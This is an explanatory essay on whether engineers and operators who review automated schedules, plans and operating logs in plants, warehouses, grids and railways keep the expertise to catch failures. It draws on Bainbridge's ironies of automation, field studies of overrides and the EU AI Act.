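# Human-AI oversight sandwiches in industrial operations: do engineers keep the expertise to catch failures?

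## What an oversight sandwich is and why expertise is in question

In an oversight sandwich, people direct an automated process at one end and check its results at the other. In industry, the automated part is mostly routine work such as scheduling jobs, recording readings and making normal adjustments. The arrangement works only if the people at both ends know enough to notice mistakes, but many of them learned by doing the work that the software now does.

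A hypothetical night shift at a chemical plant illustrates the parts of an oversight sandwich. The plant has two cooling-water pumps, a duty pump that is running and a standby. In the afternoon, the maintenance software uses vibration readings and running hours to propose taking the standby out of service at two in the morning for a new bearing. A maintenance engineer looks over the week's schedule of forty jobs and approves it. At two o'clock, an operator walks out to the pumps, checks that the standby's valves are shut, listens to the duty pump and returns to the control room. The software has already logged that the standby is out, the duty pump is running and vibration is normal.

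Engineers, planners and supervisors form the upper review layer. They set goals and limits, approve plans and may override them. They receive production targets, safety rules and the software's draft schedule, and they issue limits and an approved or amended schedule. The automated layer uses those limits, sensor readings and past work orders to produce schedules, log entries, small control adjustments and alarms. Control-room operators, field operators and technicians form the lower review layer. They check what the automation does and control the process manually when it fails. They receive the schedule, the log and the alarms, and they also observe the plant directly, including noises and smells that sensors may miss. They complete the scheduled work, correct the record and phone when something looks wrong.

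Factories seem to be moving this way. In Fortune (2025), Norbert Jung, who heads the factory-software supplier Bosch Connected Industry, described supervisors who coordinate software agents as well as people, and maintenance teams who work alongside diagnostic agents. His company stands to benefit from this shift, so his account is useful as a report of the direction but not of how common these practices are.

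Neither reviewer sees everything the software did. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of AI automation, defines an "AI chain" as a series of steps that AI carries out while a person verifies only the output of the last one. In the pump example, the software goes from a sensor reading to an estimate of wear, then to a priority, then to a slot in the schedule, and the engineer sees only the slot. Chaining saves time because the engineer checks once instead of four times, but it also lowers the odds of a correct result because every step has to succeed. If each of the four steps went right 95 per cent of the time (an arbitrary figure) and failures were independent, the whole chain would go right about 81 per cent of the time. The engineer has to catch the remaining errors at the end, which is possible only if they can tell from a line in a schedule that the software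 misjudged a bearing.

The engineer's signature does not show whether she can catch a failure. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* warns factories against treating approval as oversight, because the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify which decisions need approval, how fast a person must respond or what evidence they should get. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening in it. Intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it. The engineer with forty jobs on her screen has the control, since she can remove the pump job with one click, but she may lack the understanding to recognise when she should.

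### Where the name comes from

The "sandwich" label originated in office and software work, and nobody has a clear claim to have coined it. The best-documented version comes from Every, a media and software company. In the company's podcast transcript *The AI Sandwich*, the engineer Kieran Klaassen explains how he and a colleague, Trevin Chow, reworked a method of programming with AI agents. They concluded that people mattered most at the beginning, when they decide what problem to solve, and at the end, when they judge the result. Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, compared this to a sandwich, and the company published the phrase on 22 April 2026 in *You're the Bread in the AI Sandwich*.

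The phrase was already in use. The Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *AI Sandwich* (2026), a glossary entry that dates from 22 March at the latest, describes a top, a middle and a bottom layer and calls the phrase a newer term. Russell Reynolds' *Use the 'AI Sandwich' for a Human Approach to New Technology*, an undated article from an executive-search firm, starts with human insight, follows it with AI analysis and ends with a human decision. Fortune (2026) reports a "decide-execute-deliver" variant. The pattern is older than the sandwich name. In OSPI (2024), Washington State's schools office told teachers to begin every use of AI with human inquiry and end it with human reflection, and called this "Human AI Human". AI safety research uses "sandwiching" to mean something different, an experiment in which the model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than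 the experts who judge the outcome. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes this method, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses it.

The office version does not carry over to a plant unchanged. At Every, the same person can handle the human steps at both the start and the end, and can click around a finished feature until it feels right. In a plant, different people on different shifts handle those steps, and the person at the end may have only minutes. Klaassen, who studied composition, compares the two ends to composing and performing, and the middle to practising a piece a hundred times, which he finds rather boring. But performers become able to perform by practising, so the comparison is more awkward for the sandwich than he seems to notice.

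### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had raised this problem for process plants four decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. The designer automates whatever can be specified and leaves the operator with the rest, which tends to be an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. The two main ones are checking that the automation works and, when it does not, taking over or calling somebody more experienced.

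Taking over from automation is harder than the work it replaced. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, and the usual actions may not control it. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average at that moment.

The operator is likely to have less skill. Bainbridge gives the example of changing the level at which a process runs. An experienced operator makes as few adjustments as possible and moves the output smoothly to its new value, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. The experienced operator has a feel for how much to adjust and when, but that feel deteriorates without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. When the output starts to swing, the out-of-practice operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own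 last adjustment. They then have to correct their own errors as well as the original fault.

Knowledge also depends on use, because people recall what they use often. Bainbridge holds that people develop working knowledge of a process only by applying what they know and seeing whether it was right. Classroom teaching without practical exercises leaves them with facts they barely understand and soon forget. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to invent a strategy from working knowledge, because written procedures cannot cover every case.

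Bainbridge's argument also implies a delay, which may be the part that matters most for a firm automating today. The first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former manual operators. She describes them as "riding on their skills", which later generations cannot be expected to have. A plant can therefore run well for years after automation, with reviewers who catch failures, even though the manual work that built their skills has gone. She reported "some concern" about this, not a finding.

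Supervisors, in the upper layer, have the same problem. She points out that if an operator's job is to call the supervisor, the supervisor can't take over either without having reviewed the relevant knowledge and practised the manual skill. She predicts that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which is the opposite of how most training budgets are set. These systems rarely need a person to step in, whereas a plant with frequent alarms gives its operators plenty of experience in their daily work.

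*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that offers indirect evidence, because Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and did not follow a group of operators through automation to measure what they lost. Some of the results she cites suggest that automation can help. Pilots in one study reported planning more under autopilot during aircraft emergencies, presumably because it freed them to think, though they planned less in abnormal environmental conditions. Strauch, in a 2017 paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016, and judged the problems it raised still unresolved. Citation counts don't show that the paper is right, but Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, also drew on accidents in which he saw the same ironies.

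Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, software that carries out many steps with little human direction. They claim that extended use of such systems wears down the abilities needed to oversee them, or in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper, and much of its recent evidence comes from programmers and people writing essays. The claim is therefore plausible for a control room, but the paper does not show that it holds there.

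### Four problems that look alike

When a reviewer misses a fault, the cause may be any of four things, and writers on automation often run them together.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person or workforce once had, because the work no longer uses it. For example, an operator who used to bring a reactor smoothly to a new temperature by hand now sends it into oscillation. The remedy is practice, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where a plant would find that laughable, time on a simulator.

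Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work through which people used to learn it. Suppose the engineer in the night-shift example joined the plant after it adopted the scheduling software. The draft schedule takes the standby pump out of service for bearing work and the duty pump out for a motor inspection during the same hours. Each job is reasonable on its own, so she approves both, leaving the plant without cooling water. A planner who had built schedules by hand would have run into that conflict in the first month. A refresher course would do little for her because she never learned the skill. She needs to build schedules herself, supervised by someone who knows the plant, and see how they turn out.

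The out-of-the-loop problem is a slow or poor response by someone who has not been following the process, even if their skill is intact. For example, when a cooling circuit leaks slowly, the automatic controller may open the supply valve a little wider every hour, keeping the level on the screen flat until the valve is fully open and the level drops. Bainbridge says automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way. An operator who handled the same leak perfectly on a simulator last week may still not know what has been happening tonight. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from automation after an alarm doesn't have that time. They need information that more practice won't supply. The remedies are a display of what the controller has been doing, an alarm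 on unusual valve movement, and an automatic response that holds or shuts down the process while the operator catches up.

Automation bias means accepting an automated output, or missing a fault the system did not flag, because one relies on the system. For example, an operator who knows what a bad bearing sounds like may hear one in the duty pump, read "vibration normal" on his handheld screen and sign off anyway. One promising change is to have him record what he hears before the software's verdict appears. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed more readily with an AI system's decision when they saw it before forming their own. Planting false readings to keep him alert could make him stop trusting the software, which is why Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially.

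A simple trial can help to separate the four problems. The operator goes back to a pump with a rough bearing and has time to inspect it without seeing the software's verdict. If he finds the fault, he has the skill, and the trouble was either the verdict he read or information he lacked that night. Showing him a false "normal" in a second trial would help to tell which. If he cannot find the fault, the next step is to check his work history for whether he once found such faults unaided or never learned to. A plant that skips this and sends everybody on a simulator course may spend the money and still have operators approve bad bearings. The problems can also occur together, and an operator who is unsure of his own ear will probably rely more on the software.

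A plant ultimately needs verification capacity, the ability of its staff to detect a specified error without the automated checker. The error has to be specified because a team may reliably hear a failing bearing but never spot a schedule that takes both pumps out of service at once. The question to test is whether reviewing the AI's work maintains this ability. On Bainbridge's account, that depends on what the reviewer does. An engineer who reworks a third of the schedule each week and hears how the jobs went is still using her knowledge and learning where it was wrong. An engineer who approves forty jobs with a click and hears back only when something breaks gets almost no practice, even though both hold the same job on paper.

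## How engineers set limits and approve automated schedules

Before the engineer at the chemical plant opens her list of forty jobs, other people have settled much of it by choosing what the scheduling software should minimise, which limits it must not break and which of its proposals need a signature. After she signs, a supervisor may override part of the plan, and the software may not receive that correction before it produces the next one. Each step relies on knowledge of the plant, and an early mistake is hard to spot later.

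### What a scheduler calculates

An automated scheduler works from four inputs. Jobs are pieces of work, each with a duration and usually a deadline. Resources are the people, machines and parts that the jobs use. Constraints are rules about which combinations are acceptable, and the objective is a formula that gives every complete schedule a score, such as its total cost. The software searches for the schedule with the best score that satisfies all the constraints.

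The cooling-water pumps show how much depends on those inputs. For each hour of the week, let s equal 1 if the standby pump is out of service and 0 if it is available, and define d the same way for the duty pump. The plant must always have a working pump, so s + d ≤ 1 in every hour. If nobody enters that rule and lost production costs least between two and three in the morning, the cheapest schedule may well put both pump jobs in that hour, leaving the plant without a working pump. The software will still label this schedule optimal, which is correct under the rules it was given.

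In a factory, several such calculations feed into one another. *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people work with planning systems, traces the sequence from a demand forecast to a master schedule of what to make and when, then to a list of materials, and finally to the order of jobs on each machine. The review distinguishes structural complexity, which comes from the number of items and resources, from complexity caused by uncertainty, such as a breakdown or a late delivery. Computers handle the first well but have more difficulty with the second, because a system holds only part of the relevant information and may not get an update in time.

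A planner can fill some of that gap. She may know that one supplier marks parts as dispatched while they are still in its warehouse, or that the only technician who has fitted this type of bearing is on holiday. She can also change the problem by phoning a customer to ask for two more days. Researchers have rarely studied this side of the work. Azani and colleagues found 59,404 publications on production planning. Of these, 856 touched on the human role, and only 24 dealt with it closely enough to review.

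### Choosing the objective

Senior managers and the analysts who build the model usually choose its objective together, over weeks, using cost figures and delivery promises. They may not look at it again for a year. Their typical mistake is to leave out something so obvious to experienced people that nobody wrote it down.

DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes such a case from inside a large manufacturer with plants on several continents, where dozens of production planners had coordinated their work through spreadsheets. His team's first model maximised contribution margin, roughly what sales bring in beyond the costs that vary with output. In its plans, production swung from one product to another each month, but plants can't change pace that quickly and suppliers had assumed steady volumes. The planners had always smoothed production by hand, but they thought of this as common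 sense and not as a second objective. The team then had the model first maximise profit, then choose the plan with the smallest monthly swings from the plans close to that maximum.

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, heard similar stories from managers in Spanish service companies. At a retail chain, the pricing algorithm maximised margins, but store managers sometimes needed to clear excess stock, so staff changed the model directly. At a hotel company, an algorithm that selected photographs for travel sites kept choosing pictures of young women in swimming pools. Bookings were good, but the marketing manager thought they didn't suit the brand and had the algorithm adjusted.

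In all three cases, somebody knew the business well enough to recognise that a high-scoring output was wrong. A planner who had never tried to make a plant follow a jagged production plan might have accepted the first model's answer because its margin was higher.

### Setting hard limits

Engineers and planners from each function supply the constraints, drawing on equipment ratings, contracts, staffing and safety rules. The list of constraints grows over years. Some limits may be missing, like the pump rule above, and others may contradict each other or remain after they are no longer needed.

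DeJans describes three planners whose requirements contradicted each other. One said the plant needed to make at least 600 units of a popular product, another said no product could take more than 40 per cent of output, and a third said the plant could make 1,000 units at most. Forty per cent of 1,000 is 400, so no plan could satisfy all three. When the plant planned with spreadsheets, somebody would have adjusted a forecast without telling the others, hiding the conflict. The optimisation software identified the smallest set of rules that could not all hold, and the planners had to decide which one to relax. The planner responsible for the 600-unit minimum eventually said that some deliveries could move to the following month.

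He calls limits that stay in force after the reason for them is gone "ghost constraints". He once watched a supply planner spend 45 minutes meeting a supplier's minimum order that had expired two quarters earlier. To find such limits, his team let the software break them, but with a penalty subtracted from the profit in proportion to the size of the violation, at a rate the planners choose. Suppose a contract requires 500 tonnes, the penalty is $100 a tonne, and the best plan buys only 420. Buying 80 tonnes less must then add at least $8,000 to profit before the penalty, and the planners can ask whether the minimum is worth that. One procurement manager found this way that a three-year-old minimum was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars every planning cycle, and removed it the same afternoon.

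This technique suits commercial limits but would be dangerous for the pump rule. If the software can break a rule by accepting a penalty, it will eventually schedule the plant to run without cooling water for a valuable enough order. Azani and colleagues describe a scheduling method that lets planners adjust soft constraints but keeps hard ones fixed. Someone still has to sort the limits, and the software's output is little help. A ghost constraint and a safety limit that matters once in ten years look the same on the screen, because both cost money and neither has prevented anything lately. To tell them apart, the engineer needs to know why each limit exists. A plant can make this easier by recording a reason, an owner and a review date beside every limit, though the record won't replace a process engineer who understands what happens when cooling stops.

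### Deciding what needs approval

A person cannot approve every automated decision. Manufacturing Today describes a system that works on production plans overnight and by morning has a long queue of recommendations, all waiting for a signature. Manufacturing Today advises firms to sort decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty. A small stock adjustment within agreed tolerances can go ahead without approval, while a change to a production recipe goes to a person.

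The same action can belong in different classes depending on what the plant is doing. Stopping a machine during a planned changeover is harmless, but stopping it halfway through a time-sensitive process may ruin the product. Leonor Marques of Critical Manufacturing, which sells software that tracks production on the factory floor, told the magazine that sensor readings alone don't show which product is on the machine or how the equipment is set up. She has a commercial interest in this point, but it applies to any approval rule that ignores the state of the plant.

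The magazine recommends that operations, engineering, business and IT staff draw up these rules together, and that one named person remain responsible for each type of decision. The rules should also change with experience. Staff compare the software's recommendations with the judgement of experienced colleagues, and if the two agree for long enough on a type of decision, the firm stops requiring approval for it. The firm requires approval again if the data get worse or conditions change.

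The last step may come too late, because if the requirement returns after three years, the person who receives the queue may never have made such a decision without help.

Salgado-Criado uses control theory, the engineering study of how feedback keeps a system on course, to distinguish control from oversight. A control system acts on a process, while oversight checks whether the control system is doing its job and has the authority to change or withdraw it. In a factory, the procedures and staff are control, and a quality committee that monitors output is oversight. Someone who approves every decision is therefore part of the control system. The engineer and her software run the maintenance schedule together, so someone else has to check how well they perform.

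That other person might be an operations manager who checks each month how many approved jobs the crew had to cancel, move or repeat. Salgado-Criado divides oversight into monitoring, in which the overseer watches for breached thresholds, and response, which ranges from overriding one decision to shutting down the control system. If nobody does this at one level of the organisation, the work falls to the level above, usually late and informally, and a regulator may be the one who eventually notices the problem.

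He based the practical half of the framework on hour-long interviews with ten managers from airlines, hotels, banks and retailers between March and May 2023. From these he identified five factors that shape oversight: how much a decision matters, what goals the system serves, how complex the system and its model are, what skills the overseers have, and how the organisation's culture assigns responsibility. He also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer separately as a cross-check. The study was meant to generate ideas, and it can't show which arrangements catch more errors.

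The managers' accounts are still informative about what people do. A hotel chain may set a daily price for every room type, hotel and future date, so staff look only at cases the system flags. Managers of slow systems watch dashboards and adjust parameters by hand, while fast systems need automatic alarms and a way to contain the damage. Staff examine many individual cases when a model is new, then move to summary figures as it proves reliable. Salgado-Criado sees a risk of over-reliance at that later stage. Similarly, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of products at the online retailer Zalando, while managers monitor the prices and can override them.

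Every organisation in Salgado-Criado's interviews had assigned oversight to a person, mainly so that someone would be accountable for the results. That is a sensible reason to name a person, but it doesn't make that person good at finding errors, and he cites critics who fear that the overseer becomes a scapegoat. The managers he interviewed did want overseers who knew both the business and the model's weaknesses. Some arrangements let overseers and front-line decision-makers swap roles. In a plant, the approving engineer would then go back to building schedules from time to time.

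### Reviewing the plan

A production planner or maintenance engineer usually reviews the draft plan, with a deadline and other work waiting. If the reviewer has twenty minutes for forty jobs, each job gets thirty seconds, which is too little time to compare it with the other thirty-nine and find conflicts, such as one involving a pump.

More information may not help the engineer. In one forecasting experiment that Azani and colleagues review, people who received nine data points interpreted them less consistently than people who received one, and their forecasts got worse. A more useful display might show which equipment would have no backup in each hour of the proposed schedule. She would then see the two o'clock gap without working it out from two separate lines.

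When the software used by DeJans's team produced a single best plan, planners found practical objections to it, such as an awkward changeover or a supplier who was unlikely to increase output smoothly. The team then had the software return several plans with results within a few per cent of the best. Planners could see, for instance, that the third-best plan gave up 0.3 per cent of margin but avoided the awkward changeover. To choose between the plans, a planner has to think about what the plant can carry out, which approving a single plan does not require.

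The team also ran the model overnight with many combinations of assumptions, so planners could find out what happened if a demand target fell by 5 per cent or a supplier lost a fifth of its capacity. This resembles the practice Bainbridge recommended, except that planners see how the model responds rather than how the plant does.

DeJans reports that after two years the company was making over 40,000 more units annually, had improved profit by nearly $400 million, and had cut planning cycles from weeks to hours. He worked on the project, the company is anonymous, and there is no comparison group, so these figures are one enthusiastic practitioner's view of what the project achieved. He also writes that new planners learned the job faster because the model contained knowledge that only senior staff had held before, but he does not say whether they could build a plan without it. The old process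 was also vulnerable to losing expertise, because it relied on one senior coordinator to reconcile the spreadsheets. When that person went on holiday, the plans no longer matched, even though a backup had trained for months.

Azani and colleagues describe a laboratory comparison of two kinds of computer guidance. Steering people towards a particular option improved their decisions more, but giving them relevant information and leaving the choice open helped them learn more. A firm that designs its approval screen only for quick, correct decisions may therefore limit what its engineers learn from reviewing schedules. The experiment concerned forecasting, so the size of this effect in a plant is unknown.

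### When overrides help and when they hurt

When planners or supervisors override a plan, they typically do so within the hour or the shift, using information that has just arrived or isn't in any database. They can err by making a good plan worse or by leaving a bad one in place, and field studies have mostly measured the harm from the first error.

*An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (Fransoo and Wiers, 2008) compared planners' decisions with the recommendations of a material requirements planning (MRP) system whose model represented reality adequately. The planners systematically neglected the recommendations to a large extent, and did so more when the problem was more complex. This doesn't show whether the planners or the system were right. Neglecting the recommendations more in complex cases may have been a mistake if the complexity was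 structural, because computers handle that kind better, but the planners may have had good reason if it came from uncertainty.

Experiments that measure results come mainly from retail. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports on a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, although they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it only for mature and declining ones.

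A likely explanation is that products differ in how much sales history they have. When a part is new, the tool has little data to learn from, but a merchant may have heard from garages that a certain car has started to need it. After years of sales, the data contain most of what the merchant knows. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers there improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when historical data were scarce or uncertainty was high, but they made forecasts worse when colleagues pressured them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy.

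*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment on automatic stock replenishment in which store managers also delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. The study attributes these departures from the recommendations to behavioural biases, which would make them poor examples for a system to learn from.

In warehouses, the workers who carry out an automated plan may also be the ones who depart from it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packers at the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, where an algorithm specifies which items go into which box and in what sequence. The packers deviated from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which lengthened packing time. Some had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. Others could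 not or would not follow instructions that were too intricate, and used a larger box.

These studies suggest that plants should allow overrides most freely just after something changes, such as a new product, a rebuilt unit or an unfamiliar supplier. However, profit over a few months is a fair measure of a shop's decisions about spark plugs, but it can mislead in a plant. Suppose a supervisor refuses to take the standby pump out while the duty pump sounds rough. The refusal has a cost every time, but it helps only on the rare night when the duty pump fails. In an experiment lasting one quarter, it would probably be recorded as a bad override.

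A firm can discourage overrides by making them slightly harder. Azani and colleagues cite an experiment in which forecasters accepted more of the system's suggestions if the screen asked whether they wanted to make a change, with "no" as the default, or if they had to enter a reason for the change. That sounds like an improvement for the car-parts retailer's mature products. On a maintenance schedule, though, the same design is likely to encourage automation bias, because disagreeing with the system takes more work than agreeing. For a few high-consequence jobs, a plant could require engineers to give a reason whether they accept or change the schedule, so that they also have to write why it is safe to take a pump out of service.

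Removing the option altogether has drawbacks too, because other studies in the same review found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify it. But managers in one case study kept using a poor forecasting system because they could overwrite its output. Their corrections hid how poor it was, and presumably nobody upstream had much reason to replace it.

### Feeding the override back

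An override fixes one plan, but if the software never receives the reason for it, it will make the same proposal next week and somebody will have to catch it again. Analysts or process engineers usually add the reasons to the software, working from records of what people changed, and this may take weeks. They often fail because the records show that a supervisor moved a job but not why.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move into a larger box, and had the algorithm adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the model picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The gain is modest, but random assignment makes it more believable than most figures in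 this field.

Planners can also correct the software's settings rather than edit the finished plan. Azani and colleagues report that Fransoo and Wiers proposed this, provided planners get enough feedback to know which parameter to change. If the software keeps allowing two hours for a bearing job that takes four, the engineer can correct the duration once instead of moving the job every week.

Feeding back too much is also a mistake. Azani and colleagues describe suppliers who keep updating their delivery times to avoid penalties. Each update prompts planners to intervene, which leads to overproduction and excess stock. A permanent rule made in response to a single bad night can do similar harm. The supply planner who spent 45 minutes on an expired minimum had been caught out once and didn't want it to happen again. An override that becomes a constraint should have an expiry date.

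The hardest case is when a company decides that overrides prevent the software from working at all. Amazon has been testing Full Facility Load Balancing, a tool that recommends moving workers between areas of a warehouse. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a newsletter item based on Business Insider reporting, says that the tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes those figures, saying they come from hypothetical models.

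El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, which relies on the same reporting, reports that managers objected to the recommendations because the software removed workers after brief dips in volume that might reverse within minutes, and took people from critical areas. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man would be better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67. Another wanted it turned off immediately and promised to explain afterwards. A product manager suspended the enforcement within minutes, according to newmoney's *Amazon*. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers found loopholes to add staff hours.

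In internal documents, Amazon argued that it could not meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions, and set a goal of much stricter enforcement in 2026. Publicly, the company says it is testing the technology at a small number of US sites and that managers still make the final staffing decisions.

The measurement argument is partly right. If a manager rejects a recommendation, the company sees the result of the manager's choice and can only guess what the software's choice would have done. But the company doesn't need to enforce recommendations everywhere to find out. It could enforce them in randomly selected hours or buildings, allow overrides in the rest, and compare the results, much as the field experiments did. The comparison would also show where managers were right to override the software.

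BloombergQuint reported that in spring 2019, Amazon executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on recommendations from a program called AutoFlow, which refreshed every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if something went wrong, but the general instruction was to leave it alone. A former head of the shipping department recalled being told to "let the train run into the wall" and learn from it. He believed his own team would have done better. Such failures are tolerable in a parcel warehouse, where they usually result in late parcels.

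At one recommendation every three minutes, a manager would face about 160 staffing changes in an eight-hour shift. Nobody can review that many carefully while also running a warehouse, so in practice the manager can only leave the system on or ask for it to be turned off.

### How much time people have on grids and railways

People still make most decisions on power grids. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that grid engineers explore solutions by hand and check them in simulations, with little automated decision support. Staff from the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the Swiss and German railways and Portugal's air traffic service co-wrote the paper. When a line is about to carry more current than it safely can, an engineer may reroute power, change what generators produce, limit consumption or use batteries. The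 grid must also stay within its limits if any single element fails. Planned maintenance makes this harder because a line out for repair leaves less room for error elsewhere.

The paper proposes an AI assistant that would recommend such actions and learn from the engineers' responses. It also defines the "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline for an effect minus the time the action needs to produce it. Any approval process could use this measure. If a line will overload at 15:00 and a generator takes 40 minutes to change its output, someone has to decide by 14:20. If the engineer needs 15 minutes to check a recommendation in a simulator, it must reach her by 14:05. If it arrives at 14:15, she has to approve it unchecked or miss the deadline. A grid operator could measure how often recommendations arrive too late to check.

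The paper describes two designs for rescheduling trains after a disruption. In the more automated one, software detects the problem, decides what to do and carries it out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority or how long a delay must be before the software acts. In the other, people and software both suggest solutions and check each other's. Emergencies require an answer within minutes, and smaller disruptions allow up to a few hours.

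These are plans for future systems, so they offer no evidence yet on how well people would catch a bad recommendation. They differ in which skills people would keep practising. In the highly automated version, a supervisor adjusts a delay threshold and no longer reroutes trains. Choosing a good threshold requires a sense of how one late train delays the trains behind it, which dispatchers have so far developed by rerouting trains. In the shared version, people still do some of the rerouting, but decisions are slower.

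### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this arrangement legally binding for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article's stated aim, which Salgado-Criado quotes, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It also mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

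Many industrial scheduling systems will fall outside these duties. The high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some pressure equipment. Software that schedules maintenance at a chemical plant probably meets neither description, even though a bad schedule could leave the plant without cooling water. Among Salgado-Criado's interviewees, only those in banking said they were responsible for high-risk systems.

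Staffing software may qualify more easily for the high-risk list, which includes AI that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. The Amazon manager wanted the software to take account of workers' size and age, a feature that could make it high-risk if a company used it in the EU.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

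Salgado-Criado points out that the Act gives no precise values for acceptable performance, so each organisation that uses a system will have to define its own operating ranges and revise them with experience. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but does not specify how an employer should establish this or how often to check again. An electricity company could appoint an experienced dispatcher in 2027 and still have that person in the role in 2032, after software had done the dispatching for five years.

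## What changes when software keeps the operating log

An engineer who approves a maintenance plan needs to know the state of the plant, and she learns much of this from the operating log. At the chemical plant with the two cooling-water pumps, an operator writing by hand might fill a page of the log in one night. He records the duty pump's bearing temperature every four hours, notes that he shut the standby pump's valves at two o'clock, lists the alarms that came up, reports a weeping seal and asks the day shift to look at a strainer. Readings, actions, alarms, defects and handover notes make up most industrial logs, though plants divide them differently between logbooks, work orders and handover sheets.

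The log is first of all a record of past operations. *eLog analysis for accelerators* (Sulc, Hellert et al., 2025) describes the electronic logbook that staff at Fermilab, a US particle-physics laboratory, have kept since 2013. The logbook covers failures, repairs, tuning and safety approvals, and operators search it for earlier cases of the fault they are dealing with. Accelerators are research machines, but crews run them from control rooms much as they would run a plant. People can also use old entries to answer questions that nobody had in mind when writing them. *LLMs to Extract Data from Logbook Entries* (Tennant, 2025) reports that large language models recovered 1,860 measurements of beam quality from nine years of entries at Jefferson Lab, another accelerator site.

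Operators also use the log to pass information to the next shift. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites case studies in which workplaces without a handover sheet repeated work. One chief executive complained that employees "keep solving the problems over and over again during shifts". Miscommunication at handover has contributed to far more serious problems in chemical processing and aviation.

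The third use, which is easier to miss, is that the log gives someone a reason to look at the plant, because they have to check a bearing temperature before they can write it down. When a sensor records the temperature instead, the record usually improves, with a reading every second rather than every four hours, but the log no longer gives anyone a reason to look.

### What operators do when nothing is wrong

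How much that matters depends on what operators do during a quiet shift. In the 1990s, the researchers Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns watched and interviewed nuclear operators during normal operation at two Canadian plants. One control room had almost entirely hard-wired analogue instruments, and the other had slightly more computer technology. *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, an account of the fieldwork, reports that it covered 27 operators and more than 200 hours.

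*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000) reports that the difficulty in monitoring normal running was picking out and pursuing the relevant findings against a noisy background. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, a talk about the study, called this work problem-solving. A common assumption had been that normal running is placid and that monitoring it is a vigilance task, in which operators wait for a rare, faint abnormality against a quiet background.

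Against a noisy background, the same alarm can be harmless or serious. While fitters have the standby cooling-water pump open, its low-pressure alarm doesn't indicate a fault. Two days later, with the pump back in service, the same alarm may mean that the plant has lost its backup. The display is identical in both cases, so only someone who knows about the repair can tell which it is.

The nuclear operators found their own ways to suppress meaningless changes, make important information stand out and create information that the designers had not provided. Roth called this "finishing the design". An operator at the chemical plant who distrusts a bearing might similarly set a temporary alarm just above its current temperature.

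Taking readings by hand may support active monitoring, because it brings the operator to each instrument at fixed times and puts the new figure under the last one, where a drift is easy to see. But this is an inference, because the fieldwork compared control rooms with different technology, not crews who took readings by hand with crews whose software did it. The findings also give some reason to doubt it, since operators who monitor actively look for information whether or not a form requires it. An operator who copies forty numbers without thinking about them might learn more about the plant by spending that half hour looking into whatever is bothering him.

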